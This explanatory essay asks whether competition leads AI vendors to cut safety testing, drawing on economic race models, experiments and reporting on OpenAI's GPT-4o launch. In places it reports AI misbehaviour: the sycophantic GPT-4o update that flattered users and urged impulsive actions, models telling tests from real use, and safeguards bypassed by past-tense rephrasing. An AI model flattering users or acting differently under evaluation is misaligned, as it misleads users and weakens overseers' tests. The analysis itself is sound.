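# Do AI vendors cut corners on safety work, and what rewards those that do not?

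## Safety work and why buyers cannot easily check it

An AI vendor, or supplier, is a company that develops AI systems or supplies them to others. Vendors do most of the safety work on their own products, which includes the testing, safeguards, monitoring, security and research meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Customers, governments and the public see little of this work directly, so they rely on what the company publishes and on failures that become public. As in other industries, this raises the question of whether competition and weak governance lead companies to do less safety work than they promised or than their products need, and whether the market favors the companies most willing to cut corners.

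### The vendors and their safety work

Few companies develop frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok) as the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares vendors against European testing rules, adds the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to draft those rules assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them. Many more firms build products on other companies' models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that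 depends on it.

Safety work starts before training and continues for as long as the model is in use. Alignment work is meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. Many vendors also publish a safety framework and a system card (or model card). The framework is a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The card reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model.

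| Step | What the vendor does | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Filters dangerous material out of the data; trains the model to follow intentions and refuse harmful requests | Research staff; computing power for extra training |
| Evaluation | Runs standard tests; has specialists attack the model ("red-teaming"); checks for dangerous skills in biology or hacking | Weeks before launch; specialists; computing power for long, repeated runs |
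| External testing | Gives outside evaluators access, sometimes to a version with few safeguards | More weeks; support staff; some risk of leaks |
| Safeguards and security | Filters requests and answers; vets users; protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft | Engineers; computing power on each request; customers whom the filters wrongly block |
| Release decision | Compares results with the safety framework; writes the system card; delays or restricts the model if necessary | Senior staff time; sales and lead over rivals |
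| Monitoring | Watches for misuse; closes accounts; pays for bug reports; investigates incidents | Permanent staff and running costs |

Few prices for the separate steps are public, but there is some public guidance on the time and staff they need. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Evaluation teams should include people with a doctorate or comparable experience, and engineers with time to find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

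A month's delay matters a lot when rivals are close. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

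Computing power is the other scarce input. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's spending commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 computing budget. Evaluations, training runs and paying customers all need the same kind of chips, so a long evaluation takes up computing power that the vendor could use for research or sales.

### What counts as cutting corners

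Cutting corners means knowingly skipping or weakening a safety step to save time or money or to keep up with rivals. The step must be one that the vendor promised, a rule required, or the vendor's own people judged necessary. Suppose that Halden AI, an invented company, has promised four weeks of tests on whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its managers would be cutting corners if they stopped the tests after one week and released the model because a rival had announced a launch.

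Small changes to the story give different verdicts:

- **Honest error.** Halden runs all four weeks, but a faulty script makes the model refuse questions it could have answered. The danger score comes out too low and nobody notices.
- **Justified streamlining.** Halden's promise allows it to reuse results for weaker models. The new model is a smaller version of one that went through the full four weeks, it scores lower on every relevant test, and the system card explains the reuse.
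- **Real disagreement about risk.** Some of Halden's researchers want an additional test of whether the model can manipulate voters. Others think the danger slight and the test uninformative. No promise or rule covers it, and the head of safety skips it and records the reasons.

Once a promise or a rule requires a safety step, a company can't justify skipping it by saying it disagrees with the step. If it has come to think a promised test is pointless, it can say so and change the promise before the launch. A harder problem is that commercial pressure can shape what a manager sincerely believes about risk. From outside, all of these cases may look the same: a test is missing, or is shorter or weaker than it should have been. Telling them apart requires knowing who knew what, and when. Those facts are in internal messages and test logs, so much of the useful evidence comes from lawsuits, investigations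 and former employees.

### Selection, pressure and inability

If a vendor's safety work does fall short, there are at least three possible explanations, and they make different predictions.

If selection is the cause, buyers and investors attract or keep vendors willing to skimp on safety, while careful vendors leave the market or never enter it. Vendors should then differ in lasting ways, even under the same laws and facing the same rivals, and the careless ones should gain ground. A reliable public measure of safety should change which companies do well.

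According to the pressure explanation, a company's character matters much less, because any company under the same competitive pressure would skimp on safety. The same vendor should take more care when it has a comfortable lead and less when a rival is about to launch. Promises should weaken as competition tightens, and companies with very different founders should start to behave alike. Economists have formalized this logic in models of racing. If this explanation is right, a rule binding all the rivals would reduce skimping far more than replacing a chief executive, which would have little effect.

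Inability means that nobody yet knows how to do the work well. Bengio and colleagues offer considerable support for this explanation. Developers cannot always predict what a model will do after training, and they cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that it will avoid a specific harmful behavior. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Researchers have got around safeguards just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. If this explanation is right, failures should also occur at well-funded developers in no hurry, they should surprise the people who ran the tests, and research should reduce them more than fines would.

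More than one explanation can hold at once. A company that drops a promised test because a rival is close fits the pressure explanation, but it may also be a survivor in a market that had already driven out companies that would have kept the test. A comparison, such as one company before and after its lead shrank or several companies under one rule, is more informative than a single episode. Inability also makes the other two explanations harder to detect, because where no good test exists, it is difficult to tell a cursory test from a thorough one.

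### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes decent code, but cannot easily check whether its maker tested it properly for dangerous skills. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security, but find that outsiders can see little of the detail. Published material rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Even when a developer lets outside assessors in, it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Outsiders fall back on proxies such as the volume of publications, which *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a post on a personal website, uses to estimate how much of each company's research goes to safety.

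Economists have a standard account of what hidden quality does to a market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as the example. The owner knows whether the car is a bad one, a "lemon", and the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and owners of good cars prefer to keep them. The name for this process is adverse selection: careful sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from careless ones. (The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) singled out the article when it explained Akerlof's share of that year's economics prize.)

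In an invented example, a careful AI product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while a careless one is worth 50 and costs 30. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay the average value of the products on the market. If *s* is the share of careful products, the price is 100*s* + 50(1 − *s*), or 50 + 50*s*.

| Share of careful products | Price | Careful seller's profit | Careless seller's profit |
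|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| 60% | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| 20% | 60 | −10 | 30 |
| 0% | 50 | (none left) | 20 |

Careful sellers break even when the price, 50 + 50*s, equals their cost of 70, which happens when the share of careful products, s, is 40%. Below that share they lose money on every sale and leave, so only careless products remain and the price falls to 50. If buyers could see quality, they would pay up to 100 for a careful product, giving its maker a profit of up to 30, against at most 20 for the careless maker. When buyers cannot see quality, the careless seller earns 40 more than the careful one at every price. This gives newcomers a reason to copy the cheaper method, so the share of careful products can start to fall even when it is well above 40%.

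In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold at all, although buyers value every car at 1.5 times what it is worth to its owner. Car quality, measured by that worth to the owner, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners offer only cars worth less to them than the price *p*, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers will therefore pay at most 0.75*p*, which is always less than the price.

Two features of the frontier AI market weaken the analogy with Akerlof's used-car market. First, the sellers are few, known by name and hoping for repeat business, unlike a stranger selling a used car. Second, Akerlof's argument depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer, and he notes that trade continues if both sides share the same estimate of quality. If AI vendors themselves cannot measure how safe a model is, the market need not collapse in the way he describes, but it does not reward extra care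 either.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the buyers' side of the theory. Its 330 participants each faced 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, which were right 15% of the time, while the good systems were right 90% of the time. When participants had no information about the systems, they overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates hardly improved, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

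In another version, participants saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the lemons also had a high score. The labels helped participants get about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three systems were lemons, and about 0.8 more when six were. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The slow learning is striking because getting 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong is a much more obvious defect than a skipped safety test. But the experimenters replaced the pool of systems after each decision, so buyers could not return to a good supplier or avoid a bad one. They also fixed the prices and used no real sellers. The result supports the premise that buyers judge hidden quality badly, but it does not show whether careful sellers would leave the market.

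### Unseen effort and harm to outsiders

Adverse selection concerns what kind of company the seller is, whereas moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when others cannot observe the care or will bear the loss. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* (2025), a paper on AI agents as hired workers, a client faces adverse selection when it cannot observe the worker's type, θ, and moral hazard when it cannot observe the worker's action, *a*. In the example above, a vendor that has sold a product as careful for 80 can save 40 by quietly leaving out the work. A company can be careful in January and give in to that temptation in June, so moral hazard is closer to the pressure explanation than to selection.

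An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 per sale and prevents harm worth 20 to strangers, but does nothing for the customer. Even a customer with perfect information has no selfish reason to pay for it. Audits can help buyers recognize careful work, but they do not solve this problem by themselves.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why companies may underinvest in safety. Incentives weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many AI harms fall on third parties. Their example is a system that creates sexual images of people without consent, which causes the victims psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. A vendor that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Existing law allows victims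 to seek compensation, but it may be hard to trace a harm to a design choice, or to divide responsibility among the developer, the application builder and the user.

Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations advised on the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its industry reviewers. The report establishes by reasoning that vendors have a motive to underinvest in safety, but it does not measure how often they do so or by how much.

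### Whether bad products lose customers

A serious counterargument is that unreliable products lose customers. Akerlof himself described ways markets cope with hidden quality, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. Disappointed customers can retaliate by no longer buying anything sold under that brand. AI vendors sell subscriptions and metered access that many customers can cancel, and a business can try several models on the same task. Safety also overlaps with usefulness, since a coding agent that ignores instructions and deletes files is both dangerous and a bad product.

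Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that these forces are strong. He concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but describes an opposing "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that after he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect among customers, though only "sometimes". Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and his best evidence concerns hiring, where applicants may know far more about a vendor than an ordinary buyer does.

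The argument works best for frequent faults that the paying customer notices. It is weaker for a rare disaster, which may not happen until long after the purchase, and weaker still when the victim is not a customer and so cannot cancel a subscription.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but doubts that it is a clean signal. Candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, and rivals may then overrate its importance to recruits. Mowshowitz also considers the standard at the "top" of this race "woefully inadequate". If that is right, even a vendor whose reputation for care wins it customers and staff could be doing too little.

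## An experiment on racing and the economics of cutting corners

Customers and recruits may reward a careful vendor, but in a close race the extra care can also make it lose the lead. Researchers cannot control how close real companies are to their rivals in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had ordinary people act as rival developers and recorded their choices.

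### The race game

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and played in pairs. Each player acted as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player earned 2.4.

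The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players could not plan to speed up in the last round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Players who made Unsafe moves risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Each player could see the other's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

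| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe share of actual choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

In the two riskier versions, two players did far better if both always played Safe than if both always played Unsafe. But a player could beat a rival who always played Safe by half a step with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, that move carried a 10% risk of a setback and gave the player an expected total of about 99 points. In the version with a 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe. An Unsafe move there was hardly misconduct, since it also harmed nobody outside the game.

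### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe moves was 56% in both versions. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

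The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Players chose Unsafe more often in it than in either of the other versions, but each difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The three versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analyzed participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The differences between versions are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

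The main findings come from analyses that the two researchers had not planned in advance, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival did. In a regression that includes both players' last moves and their positions, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe.

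Part of this apparent imitation may reflect some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, which would also make the two players' moves look alike. A model in the supplementary material allows for such differences. For a player who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.3 in that model, compared with 1.9 in the closest main regression. The 1.3 estimate narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

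The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. That estimate is significant if the regression includes the player's first move of the game (p = 0.048), but not without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

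Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later, though this association shrinks once the regression accounts for what happened in between. This is weak evidence of lasting differences between people, which the selection explanation depends on.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population with four strategies. One always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Strategies that earn more points spread through the population. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the three versions, but it fits best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread, so it only weakly supports the theory. More usefully, it shows that always playing Safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels, because a player who opens with Unsafe and then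 copies a Safe rival wins by half a step at little risk.

### From players to companies

Every pair in the experiment raced under the same competitive rules, and nobody developed the technology alone or with a weaker incentive to win, so the results do not show how much Unsafe behavior competition itself causes. The researchers acknowledge that the link between one player's move and the next is a correlation, and that the game leaves out regulators, reputation and harm to outsiders.

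There are other differences. The prize was £2, and one person made each decision in under two minutes. In a company, engineers, lawyers and directors may argue over the same decision for weeks. Players also learned at once whether a rival had played Safe, while AI companies can often only guess at each other's safety work. (Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.)

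The experiment shows that people don't have to be reckless to cut corners. Nobody picked these players for their willingness to take risks, and their choices among gambles did not predict their behavior, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when the risk to themselves was high. This fits the pressure explanation better than the selection explanation, though only for a short game with small stakes.

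### Two firms and one prize

A simpler example shows why careful firms might behave like this, and why making them pay for accidents may not stop them. Two firms compete for a market worth 100. If they develop at the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one skips safety work to go faster, it wins 80% of the time. Going fast carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs the firm 20 and outsiders 200, so the expected cost is 2 for the firm and 20 for outsiders.

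| | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's expected payoff, paying only its own loss | 50 | fast 78, careful 20 | 48 |
| Each firm's expected payoff, paying for all harm | 50 | fast 58, careful 20 | 28 |
| Total for firms and outsiders | 100 | 78 | 56 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm that goes fast raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80% against a careful rival and from 20% to 50% against a fast one. That increase is worth 30 to the firm and speed costs it 2, so both firms go fast. Their advantages cancel out, and each ends up with 48 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had been careful. Outsiders lose an expected 40, so the combined total for firms and outsiders falls from 100 to 56.

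Now suppose a firm must pay for all the harm, 220 per accident, every time. Its expected loss rises to 22, which is still less than 30, so both firms still choose speed. To stop them, the expected private loss must exceed 30, which at a 10% chance of an accident means a bill of more than 300, well above the harm done. A firm that could go bankrupt before paying in full, or that had cheap insurance, would bear less of the cost.

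Full liability falls short because it covers only one of two externalities. The fast firm pays for the harm to outsiders, but not for the 30 it takes from its rival by winning more often. But full liability gives the firms a stronger reason to want a rule that binds them both. Such a rule would be worth 2 to each firm when it pays only its own losses, and 22 under full liability.

The result depends on how much speed helps. If a lone fast firm won only 65% of the time, speed would be worth 15 and full liability would be enough to stop both firms from rushing. The example also treats the market as a fixed prize. If customers gained a lot from getting the product sooner, some of the rushing would be justified. But the example doesn't depend on a careless manager or a deceived buyer, so it applies even where adverse selection does not.

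### The first race model

The example is related to, but simpler than, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Later work on AI races often starts from this paper. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

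Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/*n*, because each team wins with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety.

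Less intuitively, the risk in the two-team case rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival can do little safety work without losing its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result. In its model of military races, information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk, since states may discover that they are either close together or far apart.

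More competitors can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### Why firms might keep racing, or stop

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of the total to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value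 for them, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. Dziuda said in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In the same model, if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its rivals slow down too. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can also reduce the risk, because they spend part of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms.

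Executives at the leading companies have said they would slow down if others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

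Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose development may trigger a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm has reason to continue as long as a little more development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the added chance of disaster. It continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it prefers to stop if the rival also stops, so the firms have a coordination problem. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where more development is no longer worth the risk.

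This restraint can break down when firms see each other's decisions late or suspect that the rival will never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can prevent an early joint stop by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If detection is fast enough, an early joint stop becomes stable again.

Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, and harder when progress is hidden, because a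 firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

These results are consistent with the two-firm example, where most of the harm falls on outsiders. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper hold back because the disaster would destroy their own profits. That motive could apply to a catastrophe that ended the whole industry, but it gives a vendor little reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders and leave its business intact.

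### Splitting the pressure into parts

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three AI companies to separate the reasons why companies go faster than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

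A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. With monthly discount rate *r*, *N* companies, a prize worth a share π of the industry's final value, and a number κ for how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, a racing company requires a reduction of at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With Gan's numbers (*r* = 0.25%, *N* = 3, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), this comes to about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 comes from each company ignoring the losses that its risk-taking imposes on the other two. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. The companies would require only 0.25% under a common rule, because no company loses its place in the race when all of them are delayed.

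| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts the losses its risk-taking causes the others | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row is the closest to full liability. The companies still go faster than they would under a common rule, but the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half. Full liability changed nothing in the two-firm example because the firms could choose only "fast" or "careful". Gan's companies can choose any speed in between, so a higher cost slows them even when it does not end the race. Liability may therefore reduce the risk even where it falls well short of the 30 needed in the two-firm example.

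Gan's split rests on assumptions, not measurements of real companies. It assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest to match. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Removing the contest eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if that happens first, but 39% if the companies start counting each other's losses first. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

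Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter as far as it would fall under a common rule. Companies also respond to better safety work by speeding up. If all three must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, their research share rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

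Companies may find it hard to arrange a common rule themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter them from cooperating on safety, including on a joint pause.

### Vehicle tests and lenient inspectors

The models show that competition could lead firms to cut corners, but evidence of actual misconduct has to come from other industries. Most US states that test cars for excessive emissions leave the work to private firms. Bennett et al. (2013) asked in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* whether competition makes those firms more lenient. Drivers want their cars to pass, and when a car with excessive emissions passes, its pollution mostly harms other people.

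*Customer-Driven Misconduct* uses data from 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, so illegal leniency was a way to keep business. The argument applies especially where firms have little freedom to compete on price, since a station that can't lower its price can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

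This is a correlation from a trade far removed from AI development, and a testing station is more like an auditor than a software company. But the study is large and measures real behavior, and AI vendors can face the same incentive. Some customers may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, even when the refusals protect other people, and better information about safety would not change that preference.

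### Who chooses which job

Testing the selection explanation requires a different kind of evidence, on whether less scrupulous people end up in particular organizations. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) studied this among students and civil servants in India. Participants reported the results of dice rolls that nobody checked, and higher numbers earned a reward. The researchers could not tell whether a particular report was false, but a participant with a very high total had probably cheated.

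Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Among government nurses, those with high dice totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which suggests that behaviour in the dice task is related to conduct at work. The differences were modest. The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013) reported them as 6.3% for the students' job preference and 7.1% for the nurses' absences. Wang told the newspaper that the results do not necessarily apply outside India.

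The study supports one step in the selection explanation, that honesty can affect which jobs people want. It measured the students' preferences rather than whom the government hired, and concerns public service, not companies under competitive pressure. In AI, the sorting could also run in the opposite direction, as in Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices.

Hanna and Wang also found that some obvious ways of screening applicants would not work. Choosing the most able applicants would not have changed the average tendency toward corruption. Questions about attitudes to corruption, and a game that tested for it openly, did not reliably predict who wanted a government job. Hanna and Wang caution that such explicit measures may have little predictive power. An AI company that tried to screen out careless managers by asking candidates how much they value safety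 could have the same problem.

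## Testing time, lawsuits and insurance after the release of GPT-4o

The race models predict that a company with close rivals will spend less on safety. Some OpenAI employees described this kind of pressure before the company released GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, on May 13, 2024.

### One week of tests

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. That October it announced a "preparedness" team to study catastrophic risks, such as models that help users build biological weapons. If the risks were high enough, the team's protocol called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and outside auditors. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the protocol.

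In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush safety tests of GPT-4o because the company's leaders had already set a launch date in May. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

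OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, who spoke for the company anonymously, said the week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and lined up evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

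The fallback plan meant that OpenAI could have rejected the new version after a bad result and still kept its launch date. But the plan could work only if somebody had time to recognize a bad result. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time for its analysis.

None of the people quoted named a promised test that OpenAI had skipped, and the employees expected the model to pass, so it is hard to say with confidence that OpenAI cut corners. The better-supported criticism is that the leaders set the date first and the testers had to fit their work to it, as the pressure explanation predicts. A week of testing allows five business days, a quarter of the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice later treated as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

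### From months to days

Held said OpenAI would allow more time in the future. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which summarized the report, evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 they had days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models. One current tester called this "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons.

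OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

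Automation could explain part of the reduction in testing time. Software can run thousands of prepared questions through a model overnight, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. Automation is less able to replace specialists who spend weeks attacking a model and learn from each attempt.

A missing test result can be more informative than the number of days spent testing. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialized material, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI, in its safety report for the newer model o3-mini, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. No common standard required one, and OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

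OpenAI's testing time reportedly fell from six months to days while Google, Meta and xAI were competing hard with the company. The drop is consistent with competitive pressure shortening testing, but OpenAI's testing tools also changed over the same period, so a before-and-after comparison within one company can't show how much of the drop came from competition.

### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. More testing days alone might not have prevented this failure. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

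The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

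OpenAI's review before the launch produced conflicting evidence. The automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, not with how the model's manner affected ordinary ones.

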